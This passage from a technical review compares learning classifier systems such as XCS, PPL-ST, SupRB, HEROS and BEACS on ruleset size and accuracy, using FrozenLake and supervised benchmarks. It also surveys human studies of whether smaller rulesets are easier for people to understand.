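In run 9, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.81, a net loss of one correct cell out of 53 (from 44 to 43). Yet the agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal, and its slowest successful episode went from 20 steps to 93. Bishop and Gallagher explain that a few cells on the edge of the grid often cause such slowdowns. For example, an agent in the last column that chooses Right pushes against the edge and can only move by slipping. With a slip probability of 0.1, it waits ten steps on average for a slip, and half of the slips take it up instead of down.

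In run 24, by contrast, accuracy fell but the journey was half as long. Compaction presumably corrected a cell that the agent often visits and spoiled others that it rarely reaches from this corner. Two runs, 3 and 28, failed to reach the goal 100 times after compaction, and both were already among the slow runs before it. With the bad mass function, 11 of the 30 runs failed.

I think this result mostly favors compaction, since most agents performed almost as well after a drastic cut in their rules. But policy accuracy can't reliably confirm that a compacted ruleset still works. An engineer has to run the compacted agent, preferably from many starting points, because starting from a different corner could expose different mistakes.

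### PPL-ST and XCS on twelve versions of FrozenLake

A Pittsburgh system can control size more directly because it scores whole rulesets. Rulesets that can vary in length, however, are prone to *bloat*, the accumulation of rules that don't improve the score. Bishop and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by fixing the length of every ruleset in advance. PPL-DL, which uses an ordered list, and PPL-ST, which follows the strongest rule, both had 7 rules on the 4 grid, 21 on the 8 grid and 42 on the 12 grid.

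They compared PPL-DL and PPL-ST with XCSF, a variant of XCS, running each system thirty times on all twelve combinations of grid size and slip probability. They expected PPL-ST to outperform the other two more consistently as the grids got larger and the ice more slippery. The results against PPL-DL matched this expectation. The two performed equally on the size-4 grid, and PPL-ST did better on all the larger ones, so learning how much each rule is worth seems to help.

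PPL-ST had significantly higher returns than XCS in six settings, tied in two and lost in four. The six included every grid at the highest slip probability, 0.5, but not the 12 grid at 0.1 or 0.3. Because of these mixed results, Bishop and colleagues rejected the second half of their hypothesis. PPL-ST's results varied less between runs than those of the other two systems, which is useful to anyone who can train only once.

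Small rulesets compare most favourably on the 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3. PPL-ST earned a higher return than XCS there, and its best action map had 18.4 rules on average, compared with 272.2 for XCS.

The size of PPL-ST's advantage in return is less certain. A Pittsburgh system's reported performance is the score of the best ruleset in its population, measured by the same procedure that selects rulesets during training. On slippery ice these scores depend partly on luck, so the best of 336 will tend to be a little too high. XCS has only one population to test, so it gets no such benefit. PPL-ST's average score in this setting was slightly above the optimal policy's. Bishop and colleagues mention that their systems may be overfitting to the random slips in the test, but they aren't worried by it. The effect is probably small, but testing the final rulesets on fresh episodes would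 have settled the question.

### The cost in episodes

PPL-ST also needed far more experience than XCS. Bishop and colleagues gave the systems equal numbers of breeding steps by the genetic algorithm, because they considered it impractical to give XCS as many episodes as PPL-ST uses. On the slippery 12 grid, PPL-ST had a population of 672 rulesets. In each generation, every ruleset went through 10 practice episodes and then 30 test episodes from each of the 114 frozen cells:

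$$672 \times (10 + 3{,}420) = 2{,}304{,}960$$

Over 250 generations, this comes to about 576 million episodes, several orders of magnitude more than XCS used. PPL-ST's performance on the 12 grid still seemed to be improving when training ended. The same formula gives only 588,000 episodes for the non-slippery 4 grid.

Running half a billion episodes is practical in a grid simulator, where the work is easy to divide among processors, but it would be impractical on a real machine. Bishop and colleagues suggest testing each ruleset on only some of the starting states in each generation, a technique other Pittsburgh systems use on large datasets.

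The experiment therefore doesn't show which system does better with the same amount of experience. It is also hard to tell whether PPL-ST lost where it did because its rulesets were too short for those settings or because it needed longer to train. Bishop and colleagues tried only one ruleset size per grid, so their results don't show how return changes with the number of rules.

### Rulesets compared with a list of cells

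The table shows average ruleset sizes at the end of training, counted in distinct rules. The last column gives the number of frozen cells, which is the length of a plain list with one action per cell. That column and the ratios after the table are calculated from the figures of Bishop and colleagues, who don't make this comparison.

| Grid | Slip | XCS, all rules | XCS, best action map | PPL-ST, all rules (fixed) | PPL-ST, best action map | Plain list |
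|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 144.0 | 63.8 | 7 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 179.4 | 68.9 | 7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 194.9 | 83.4 | 7 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 202.5 | 108.2 | 7 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 8 | 0 | 521.4 | 261.9 | 21 | 17.8 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 594.6 | 236.0 | 21 | 17.4 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 615.7 | 272.2 | 21 | 18.4 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 591.7 | 321.0 | 21 | 18.4 | 53 |
| 12 | 0 | 1124.0 | 539.8 | 42 | 33.1 | 114 |
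| 12 | 0.1 | 1264.2 | 527.3 | 42 | 34.5 | 114 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 1458.9 | 697.6 | 42 | 35.2 | 114 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1303.1 | 790.4 | 42 | 34.1 | 114 |

XCS's best action maps are 4.5 to 9.8 times as long as the plain list. A person who wants to know what the agent does would be much better off reading the list, which has one line per cell and no conflicts to resolve.

XCS learns the value of every action, so a complete table of those values may be a fairer comparison than the list. That table would have four entries per cell, or 44, 212 and 456 entries for the three grids. XCS's full rulesets are still 2.5 to 4.6 times as long. Rules are supposed to cover many cells at once, but here XCS used several rules per table entry.

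These figures are for XCS after training, without compaction. Bishop and colleagues list a subsumption threshold among its settings but report no compaction, even though two of them had published GNMC two years earlier. On the 8 grid, GNMC at its highest setting would have left at most 212 rules in the whole population, assuming again that no action set has more than 100. That is fewer than the 272.2 in the best action map alone. A comparison with compacted XCS would therefore be fairer, and the gap would probably be much smaller than the factor of 10 to 23 in the table. Some gap would probably remain, because GNMC still keeps a rule for every action in every cell.

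PPL-ST's best action maps are 0.29 to 0.61 times as long as the list, so its rules cover several cells each. The ratio is lowest on the largest grid, as one would hope. However, Bishop and colleagues chose the rule counts of 7, 21 and 42, so the table can't show that the number of rules naturally grows more slowly than the number of cells. They found how well an agent can do with that many rules.

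The saving also shrinks if we count values instead of rules. A PPL-ST rule has nine values: four bounds, an action, three prediction weights and a variance. A reader needs all nine to resolve conflicts between rules. On the 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, 18.4 rules contain about 166 values. The plain list has three values per line (column, row and action), for a total of 159, so the two are about equal in size. PPL-DL's 21 rules have five values each, for a total of 105, but its returns on this grid were lower.

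The FrozenLake results are weak evidence that LCSs compress policies, because XCS didn't compress them at all and PPL-ST did so only to the extent that its designers required. Rules can still be useful in a task with millions of states, where nobody could write out the action for each one.

### Penalising size, or searching for two things at once

If the length of a ruleset is fixed, someone has to guess the right number of rules. The alternative is to let the length vary and make size part of the score. GAssist, a Pittsburgh system for classification, does this with *minimum description length*, a principle that favours models that are accurate and short to write down. It also penalises rulesets that are too small, presumably because a tiny ruleset can score well early in training, before the system has found good rules.

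David Pätzel and others have tried the corrected Akaike information criterion, a related statistical measure that penalizes a model for its parameters. Schönberner and colleagues report that on 54 artificial prediction tasks, evolving rulesets without crossover tended to produce more compact ones with similar errors. The best variant outperformed XCSF and came close to CART, a standard decision-tree method, with similarly compact models.

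Any single score of this kind sets a fixed trade-off between errors and the number of rules. A two-objective search, like the one behind the Mountain Car policy, leaves that trade-off to the user, whose choice can change the result considerably, as the HEROS experiments below illustrate.

### SupRB: finding rules first, then selecting them

In an ordinary Pittsburgh system, a single search must find good rules and a good combination of them at the same time. A ruleset may contain one improved rule and one worsened rule, so its score can hide the improvement. SupRB, which Heider and colleagues introduced in 2022 for supervised learning, separates the two tasks.

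To find a rule, SupRB picks a training example, favouring those the current model predicts badly, and places a small box around it. It then makes several copies of the box with randomly widened bounds (20 in the experiments), fits a linear prediction to the examples inside each, and repeats this from the best copy. When the rule has stopped improving for a while, SupRB adds it to a pool and never changes it again.

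The score for a rule combines its accuracy $o_1$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and falls toward 0 as the error grows, with the share of the input space it covers, $o_2$:

$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha^2)\,o_1 o_2}{\alpha^2 o_1 + o_2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the value that suited most of their datasets, a rule with 0.9 accuracy scores 0.74 if it covers 1% of the space, 0.88 if it covers 10% and 0.90 if it covers 50%. So the formula penalizes tiny rules heavily, but widening a rule that is already fairly broad barely raises its score.

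A genetic algorithm then selects rules from the pool. Each candidate model is a string of bits, one per rule, indicating whether the rule is included. Models score higher if they have lower error and fewer rules. SupRB alternates between finding rules and selecting them, so the weaknesses of the current selection guide the search for new rules.

Heider and colleagues compared SupRB with XCSF on four datasets, with 64 runs of each system per dataset. The errors are mean squared errors on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1:

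| Dataset | SupRB rules | XCSF rules | SupRB error | XCSF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 2.65 | 2,253 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Aerofoil noise | 26.4 | 962 | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| Concrete strength | 22.3 | 563 | 0.142 | 0.169 |
| Cooling energy | 12.8 | 1,029 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

XCSF was significantly better on the first two and SupRB on the last, while the difference for concrete wasn't significant. An overall statistical comparison gave a 63% probability that SupRB has the higher error on a dataset like these and a 28% probability that it has the lower one. That seems a modest loss of accuracy for models that are 25 to 850 times smaller. However, that size ratio is relative to the bloated XCSF populations described above, which were compacted only by removing rules without experience. *SupRB in the Context of Rule-based Machine Learning Methods* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues,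 2023), a wider comparison, again found that SupRB's models were much smaller and that its errors weren't significantly worse.

More recent work has reduced the number of rules further, at least on hard problems. In *Exploring Multi-objective Approaches for Rule Generation in Rule-based Machine Learning*, von Proeck, Wurth and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score for rules with a two-objective search. Their best version looks for rules that are accurate and match different examples than the other rules do. On aerofoil noise it typically used 18 to 24 rules, compared with 40 to 48 for standard SupRB, but its error was noticeably higher. On the other three datasets the errors were nearly the same.

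In 2022, standard SupRB had needed only about 26 rules for the aerofoil data. The count probably rose because von Proeck and colleagues tuned SupRB's settings for low error alone. A rule count therefore depends on what the researchers tuned for, as well as on the method and the task.

### HEROS and problems with a known answer

HEROS (2025), like SupRB, is a supervised learning system that evolves rules and rulesets separately. Its first phase, which is Michigan-style, evolves up to 2,000 rules for accuracy and coverage. The second evolves 100 rulesets made from these rules, treating high accuracy and few rules as separate objectives. *Phase-Alternation and Tree-Initialization to Facilitate Interpretable Rule-based Machine Learning* (Lipschutz-Villa, Bandhey and colleagues, 2026) extends HEROS to alternate between the phases and to start from rules taken from decision trees.

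Lipschutz-Villa and colleagues' tests are useful because the smallest perfect ruleset is known for some of the problems. In a *multiplexer* problem, a few of the input bits form an address that points to one of the other bits, and the answer is the value of that bit. The 6-bit version needs eight rules, and HEROS found exactly those eight in all 200 runs. The 11-bit version needs 16, and the original HEROS found the ideal ruleset in 89 of 200 runs, but it never did so on larger versions. With 37 bits, it used 211 rules when 64 are enough, and its accuracy was 56%, hardly better than guessing. BioHEL, an older evolutionary system, reached 99.5% on that problem with 61 rules. The researchers note that in their earlier work HEROS could also solve the 37-bit problem when set to put more weight on accuracy.

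HEROS did better on noisy data. It was more accurate than its competitors on five of six simulated genetic datasets, and no method learned much on the sixth, but its rulesets were still long. On the simplest dataset, where only one of 100 features matters and about three rules should be enough, the original HEROS used 70 rules on average and got 82.6% right. RIPPER, a fast rule learner from 1995 that doesn't use evolution, got 81.8% with about six. When the researchers instead used the test data to pick the final ruleset from HEROS's shortlist, the extended version used 24 rules and got 83.1%. They acknowledge that this gives HEROS an unfair advantage, but it shows that the search had found much shorter rulesets that were just as accurate.

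RIPPER and BioHEL also have a default rule, which roughly halves the number of rules they need. Lipschutz-Villa and colleagues object that when the default applies, the reader learns only that nothing else matched. A short ruleset may simply mean that the system failed to learn. On the 70-bit multiplexer, for example, RIPPER produced about four rules and was right 51% of the time.

### From supervised learning back to policies

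SupRB and HEROS train on data that contain the right answer for every example, so they can score a rule without knowing which other rules will end up in the model. In reinforcement learning, an action's payoff depends on what the agent does next, and hence on the other rules. If the selection of rules changes, the payoff predictions of every rule in the pool may be out of date. PPL-ST updates its predictions for each ruleset in every generation, which is part of why it needs so much computation. A version of SupRB for policies would need a less computationally demanding solution.

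XCSF has improved somewhat since the FrozenLake experiments of 2020 and 2022. Schönberner and colleagues describe extensions borrowed from deep reinforcement learning that improved its performance slightly to moderately on most tasks where researchers tried them. But they still conclude in their 2026 survey that large populations "remain a problem". They consider two-phase systems promising but not yet fully established.

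They also summarise an experiment by Connor Schönberner and Sven Tomforde on multi-step tasks. When each XCSF rule computed its predictions with a small neural network, the system did as well or better with the genetic algorithm switched off. Without the algorithm, it relied on randomly created rules and needed fewer than 60 on average. With linear predictions, which a person can at least check by hand, XCSF still needed the genetic algorithm to perform adequately.

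## Whether people understand smaller rulesets better

On the size-8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, PPL-ST expressed its policy in about 18 rules and XCS in about 272. The longer policy probably isn't easier for people to understand, but as of late 2026 there appears to be no published experiment in which people read a policy that an LCS evolved and tried to predict what the agent would do.

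The available evidence comes from interviews about an LCS for a factory, experiments with other kinds of rules and small models, and an experiment in which people judged whether logical statements would keep an agent safe. These studies measure different things, and a person can like or trust a ruleset without being able to predict what it will do.

### What the factory staff asked for

Heider and colleagues conducted their interviews at REHAU, a plastics manufacturer, before anyone had built the system. It was meant to help operators choose machine settings, such as the eight that control the pressure in an extruder. After a pilot interview with the head of the company's automation department, the researchers interviewed four people for about 45 minutes each: a process engineer who supervises operators, a manager from another branch, the head of the data lab, and another member of the lab.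 The engineer and the manager had started out as operators, and all four also answered on behalf of colleagues in other roles.

Most of the interviewees had never heard of LCSs. Before asking how many rules would be too many, the interviewers showed them a solution to a one-input problem and a single sample rule with eight inputs. The answers are therefore estimates by people who hadn't tried to use a ruleset of any size.

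The reported numbers have also changed. The limit for process engineers was originally 15 to 20 rules, but in Heider's 2025 summary it is about 30, or up to 100 for most requests, even though the two data lab members had regarded models with 30 to 100 rules as highly complex to analyse. The limit on matching rules fell from four to fewer than three. A designer trying to meet the factory's requirements with an LCS could therefore aim for 20 rules or for 100, depending on which paper they read. Either target is demanding, and Heider concludes in a dissertation on the subject that the major existing LCSs can't produce the kind of model the interviewees described.

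The interviewees preferred a transparent model if it performed about as well as the alternatives. If it performed substantially worse, the data lab members would replace it with a black box that had passed rigorous statistical tests. All four interviewees thought mathematical formulas were useless to operators, and the two former operators recommended two or three sentences of text. A text that short would have to leave out most of the numbers that XCSF and PPL-ST use to settle conflicts between rules.

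SupRB later produced small models for the factory, and Heider reports that the people concerned largely confirmed that the better explanations increased their trust. This is encouraging for adoption, but it is a stated attitude. Heider reports no test of whether anyone could predict the model's output or would reject a bad recommendation. One interviewee expected operators to accept suggestions as they are, as long as the predictions were correct, a habit that would make it harder for them to notice a wrong one.

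### Preferences for longer rules

The factory staff asked for small models, but people don't always prefer shorter rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowd workers 158 pairs of rules, each with one short and one long rule that covered a similar number of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The workers gave 1,002 judgments of which rule in a pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. For mushrooms and cities, they tended to choose the longer rule (the rank correlations between length and plausibility were 0.37 and 0.20). For accidents and films, length made no detectable difference.

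In one of the mushroom pairs, the long rule classifies a mushroom as edible by its gills, stalk, ring and spores, and the short one by its smell alone. Both are trivial to apply, so the workers' choice doesn't show which they understood better. The longer rule may sound more like a proper reason. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 85% of participants thought a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the extra detail fitted her description.

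Prior knowledge also seems to matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson in which 100 students compared models learned from two datasets. The students found the larger models easier to understand for a dataset about labour, which they could be expected to know something about, and the smaller ones easier for a dataset about contact lenses. In an earlier study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute.

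There is a hint of this in the factory interviews, where three of the four interviewees thought that very experienced staff might want more depth before they were convinced. If so, a search that penalises every extra condition could produce rules that novices can apply easily but experts reject.

### Speed and correct predictions

Size is a better proxy for understanding when people have to use the model than when they rate it. Huysmans and colleagues published one of the first such tests in 2011. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, people who worked with more complex models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models beyond a certain level of complexity have little practical use.

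The form of the model mattered as well. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that people in the Huysmans credit-scoring study were most accurate with decision tables and also preferred them. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. The plain list of FrozenLake cells is a table of this kind, so the result is evidence in its favour.

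Lage and colleagues also mention a 2016 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately with an unordered set of rules than with an ordered list. It would be hasty to prefer PPL-ST to PPL-DL on this basis, because Lakkaraju's method looks for rules with little overlap, whereas PPL-ST's rules can overlap freely.

The most detailed evidence about rules comes from experiments by Lage and colleagues. Participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Given some observations about an alien, they chose a suitable recommendation, checked one already provided, or said whether changing one observation would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding mainly those who failed the practice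 questions.

They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the length of each line's output, and the number of times the same terms appeared. They also varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of observations that recur in several rules. A concept could have a name and a definition on a separate line, or the rules could spell it out each time. The table shows the estimated effect on the time that people needed for a correct answer, in seconds:

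| Change to the ruleset | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Naming the concepts and defining them separately | +7.9 | +13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Introducing new concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, as did naming them. Extra lines and longer outputs had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

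So more rules slow people down, but not by much, and one new concept adds as much time as five or six extra lines. Shrinking a ruleset by inventing clever features may therefore not save readers time. In the small grid discussed earlier, the feature "the way up is clear" reduced the policy to two rules, but a rule count doesn't include the time needed to understand that feature. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the participants had to look up arbitrary definitions, while anyone can see on a map whether the way up is clear. Lage and colleagues cite work by Ute Schmid and others in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster.

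None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty therefore showed up as extra time. This is plausible, since accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time pressure. But Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility only in terms of mistakes. By that definition, the experiment gives no reason to call a two-line ruleset more comprehensible than a ten-line one.

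The number of lines also doesn't measure how much work each line requires. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports an experiment in which people worked out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand. They took longer when a model needed more operations, and simulating a neural network sometimes took more than half an hour.

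Counting operations also slightly changes how the LCSs compare. In the earlier example with four matching rules, XCSF takes 27 steps of arithmetic and comparison to choose an action, 16 of them to compute the four predictions from the coordinates. PPL-ST would also need 27 steps for four matching rules, so its method of choosing an action saves a reader no work, but the reader has fewer rules to search. On the 8 grid, PPL-ST's rules have 84 bounds to check, compared with about 2,460 for an average XCS ruleset at a slip probability of 0.3.

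The largest study tested weighted sums of features rather than rules, but it separates size from transparency better than any of the others. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

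In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, while those who could see all eight weights were less accurate even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

This is good evidence that size matters for simulatability, and it suggests that showing people the weights of a model that is too large can be worse than showing them no weights. The larger model had only eight weights, fewer than the nine values in a single PPL-ST rule. The people who saw no weights had still seen the model's predictions for ten practice apartments, which were apparently more useful than a formula with eight weights.

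### Noticing a model's mistakes

People who understand a model better should rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both. Participants saw the model's prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by copying the model, but those with the small, visible model followed it no more closely than those with the large, hidden one. In the first experiment, those with the small, visible model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence. This is a reason to be careful with the trust that the factory staff reported.

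The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected it less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed exactly where the mistake came from.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants missed the odd layout because they had so much to look at, and their later experiments support this. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In an experiment where participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who could see its weights were also better at correcting mistakes. The analysis pools the two-feature and eight-feature models, so it doesn't show whether a small transparent model is safer than a large one in this respect.

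Something similar could happen with the widened "go right" rule that leads into a hole. Someone busy working out which rectangle contains the agent may not look at what lies to the agent's right. In the factory, it might help to ask operators for their own setting before showing them the system's, and to flag unusual machine states. These display changes would be worth testing whatever the size of the ruleset.

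An LCS that raises operators' trust doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Adrian Bussone and others on systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

### Judging whether an agent will succeed

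These experiments all concern single predictions. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, come closer to policies by asking whether people can check an agent's behaviour over a whole game. Their participants read statements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for specifying what must be true and when. For example, a statement might require an agent to stay away from its opponents at every step and eventually reach a flag.

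The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a statement that constrained blue's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the statement would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. The participants included members of the public and of formal methods research groups. All had practised with feedback, and they earned more for correct answers.

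Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the 60 possible cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

The mistakes were also of the more dangerous kind, because participants were right more than half the time about valid statements but less than half the time about statements that allowed blue to lose. They were almost equally confident when right and when wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28) but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

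The statements ranged from 17 to 49 symbols and had two to four levels of nesting. Neither length nor nesting significantly affected accuracy, and neither did the choice of format (raw formula, indented English or decision tree). This is the most direct evidence against using size as a proxy, at least when the task is to verify behaviour. The evidence is limited, because even the longest statement was fairly short and scores were so low that length could not have reduced them much further. The experiment can't show that a statement of several hundred symbols would be no harder than one of 17.

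This task is probably harder with STL statements than with LCS rules. An STL statement permits every plan it doesn't rule out, so a reader has to imagine all the permitted plans and look for one that fails. A ruleset specifies one action for each state it covers. On ice that isn't slippery, this leaves only one route from any starting cell, which a reader can trace on the map. Interval rules also don't use words like "always" and "until", which even trained people misread in earlier studies. On slippery ice, however, the agent can take many routes, and a reader has to consider them all to know whether it might fall into a hole, much like the participants in the STL experiment.

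The assumption that readable symbols lead to understanding is also common outside the LCS literature. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that call this kind of logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They also describe a study in which students in a course on formal specifications interpreted individual symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations only 63%.

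### From one prediction to a policy

Bishop and colleagues infer that PPL-ST's policy is more interpretable than that of XCS because it has far fewer rules, and the evidence on speed supports this inference. The two best action maps differ by about 254 rules. At one second per line, a reader would need more than four extra minutes to answer each question about what the agent does next. This estimate is very rough because it comes from rulesets of at most ten lines, but the difference would still matter even if it were much smaller. By the same estimate, a ruleset with 25 rules would take only seven seconds longer to read than one with 18, which is slightly more than the time added by one new concept.

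It isn't clear whether these effects would be larger or smaller for someone studying a policy. Participants in the alien experiments saw a different alien in every question, so they couldn't get used to one ruleset. A person who works with the same policy for a week would probably learn to find the right rule quickly. But predicting a route means repeating the search at every step. The shortest route across the 8 grid from the top left corner takes 14 steps, so ten extra rules would add over two minutes to tracing it.

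Slippery ice adds a harder kind of question, which is whether the agent would still do the same thing if it slid into the next cell. Lage and colleagues found that questions about the effect of changing one observation were the hardest in their experiments. In the experiment on ruleset size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to make straightforward predictions, and made significantly more mistakes.

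A shortened account may also hinder someone who wants to understand the whole policy. Lage and colleagues mention a study by Todd Kulesza and others, which found that complete explanations were important for helping people form an accurate picture of what a recommendation system does. This favours a small policy that people can read in full over a large one with a short summary.

The experiments don't show how small such a policy has to be. Lage and colleagues tested at most ten lines, while PPL-ST uses 21 and 42 rules on the two larger grids, and each of its rules contains several numbers that the alien rules didn't have. The factory's limits of 20, 30 or 100 rules are also above the tested range. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that a ruleset stops being useful to a reader beyond some size, but nobody has found such a threshold for interval rules. Any such threshold is probably lower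 for an engineer who has to predict whole routes than for an operator who asks about one cell.

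## What readable rules reveal about behaviour over time

Someone who can predict an agent's next move may still not know whether the move is a good one or where the agent will end up. There are at least four things to ask about a policy:

1. What does the agent do in this state?
2. Why is that a good action?
3. What will happen next?
4. Did the designers train the agent on the goal they really had in mind?

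A reader can see what the agent does from a rule with only a condition and an action, at least where no other rule overrides it. The rule doesn't include how the environment responds, what the reward is or what people want, so a reader can't answer questions that depend on these from the rule alone.

### A rule that looks like a mistake

In a hypothetical FrozenLake grid, the top left cell has a hole to its right and the goal directly below it. The ruleset contains the rule "in this cell, go left". Most readers would take this for a bug, because the agent pushes against the edge of the grid when it is one step from the goal.

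Let $p$ be the slip probability, half of it for each sideways direction, and let $\gamma$ be 0.95 as before. An agent that always presses Left slides down into the goal with probability $p/2$. Otherwise it stays where it is and tries again, so the value of this behaviour is

$$V_L = \frac{p}{2} + \gamma\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)V_L \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_L = \frac{p/2}{1-\gamma(1-p/2)}$$

An agent that always presses Down reaches the goal with probability $1-p$. With probability $p/2$ it slides against the left edge and stays, and with probability $p/2$ it slides into the hole and gets nothing:

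$$V_D = (1-p) + \gamma\,\frac{p}{2}\,V_D \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_D = \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p/2}$$

| Slip probability | Value of always Left | Value of always Down | Average moves to the goal with Left | Chance of falling in with Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 4 | 33% |

Right and Up are worse than the better of these two in every row. So the same rule, "go left", is a serious mistake at a slip probability of 0.1, ties with the other action at about 0.33, and is optimal at 0.5. The discount factor matters too, because without discounting, waiting would not reduce the return, and Left would be best on any ice that is slippery at all.

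Something similar happens on the real 8x8 grid. With a slip probability of 0.1, the best action in cell (0,2) is Up, even though it takes the agent away from the goal, presumably because the top two rows have no holes. Bishop and Gallagher found that only 6 of their 30 trained XCSF systems chose Up there, and the other 24 chose Right. A reader who judged the rules by common sense would probably have approved of the 24 systems that chose the worse action.

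### What payoff predictions add

XCS and XCSF rules also predict payoff, which gives a reader part of the reason for an action. Suppose XCSF has learned the corner cell perfectly at a slip probability of 0.5. Its estimates are 0.87 for Left, 0.71 for Down, 0.62 for Up and 0.46 for Right. (Down is 0.71 here but 0.66 in the table because these estimates assume that the agent switches to the best action after the first move.) The agent chooses Left because its predicted payoff is highest.

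The reader still can't see how the agent will earn the payoff. A payoff of 0.66 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the goal on its ninth move, or that it reaches the goal on its first move two-thirds of the time and otherwise falls into a hole. Anyone responsible for the agent would want to know which, and PPL-ST's variance would be an unreliable clue.

Payoff predictions can also make a bad rule look harmless. At a slip probability of 0.1, the correct estimates for the corner cell are 0.94 for Down and 0.90 for Left, a gap of only 0.04. The estimate for Left assumes that the agent chooses Left once and acts optimally afterwards. A policy whose rule for this cell is "go left" repeats Left every time the agent stays there, and its true value is 0.51. The same kind of repetition explains why some compacted XCSF agents took twice as long to reach the goal even though they had lost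 the correct action in very few cells.

### Rules that predict the next state

*Anticipatory* learning classifier systems add a third part to each rule, the effect, which is a prediction of what the agent will perceive after the action. The standard system of this kind is ACS2. Orhand and Ayadi (2025), in *Towards a neurosymbolic approach based on Anticipatory Learning Classifier Systems and Ontologies*, give examples from a maze in which the agent perceives only the eight squares around it. One of their rules amounts to this:

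> IF there is a wall to the east and a path to the south, THEN go north, and EXPECT walls to the north, north-east and south-east and a path to the east, with the rest unchanged

ACS2 learns such rules mainly by comparing what it perceived before and after each action and correcting the rules that predicted wrongly. It can do this without reward, so it can build a map of its environment before it has found the goal. Unold and Franczyk (2026), in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*, count a rule as reliable once its quality, a running measure of how well it predicts, exceeds 0.9.

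With these rules, a reader can see where the agent is heading by following it from one rule to another when the state predicted by the first matches the condition of the second. To do the same with XCS rules, the reader would need a separate map and would have to know how the actions work.

The basic version of ACS2 predicts a single next state, which is a problem on slippery ice. In the corner cell at a slip probability of 0.5, the best single prediction for Left is "nothing changes", and it is right only three times out of four, so the rule should rarely count as reliable. *Accurate and Interpretable Representations of Environments with Anticipatory Learning Classifier Systems*, a 2022 paper by Orhand and others, introduced a system called BEACS to deal with this. Its rules can list several next states and count how often each one occurred. After 400 attempts at each action, ideal counts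 for the corner cell would be:

| Action | Reached the goal | Stayed in the cell | Fell into the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Down | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The strange rule makes sense because choosing left, though slow, never ends in the hole. A reader can put the frequencies into the equations above to check that avoiding the hole is worth the delay.

An earlier method stored separate probabilities for each part of the perception, which could combine into states that don't exist. If an agent at (3,3) tries to move down and may slip, it can land on (3,4), (2,3) or (4,3). Separate probabilities for the column and the row would also allow (2,4), which it can't reach in one move. BEACS avoids this because it counts whole states. In all 23 test mazes, where a quarter of all actions could be replaced by random ones, its probabilities were closer to the true ones than those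 of two earlier systems.

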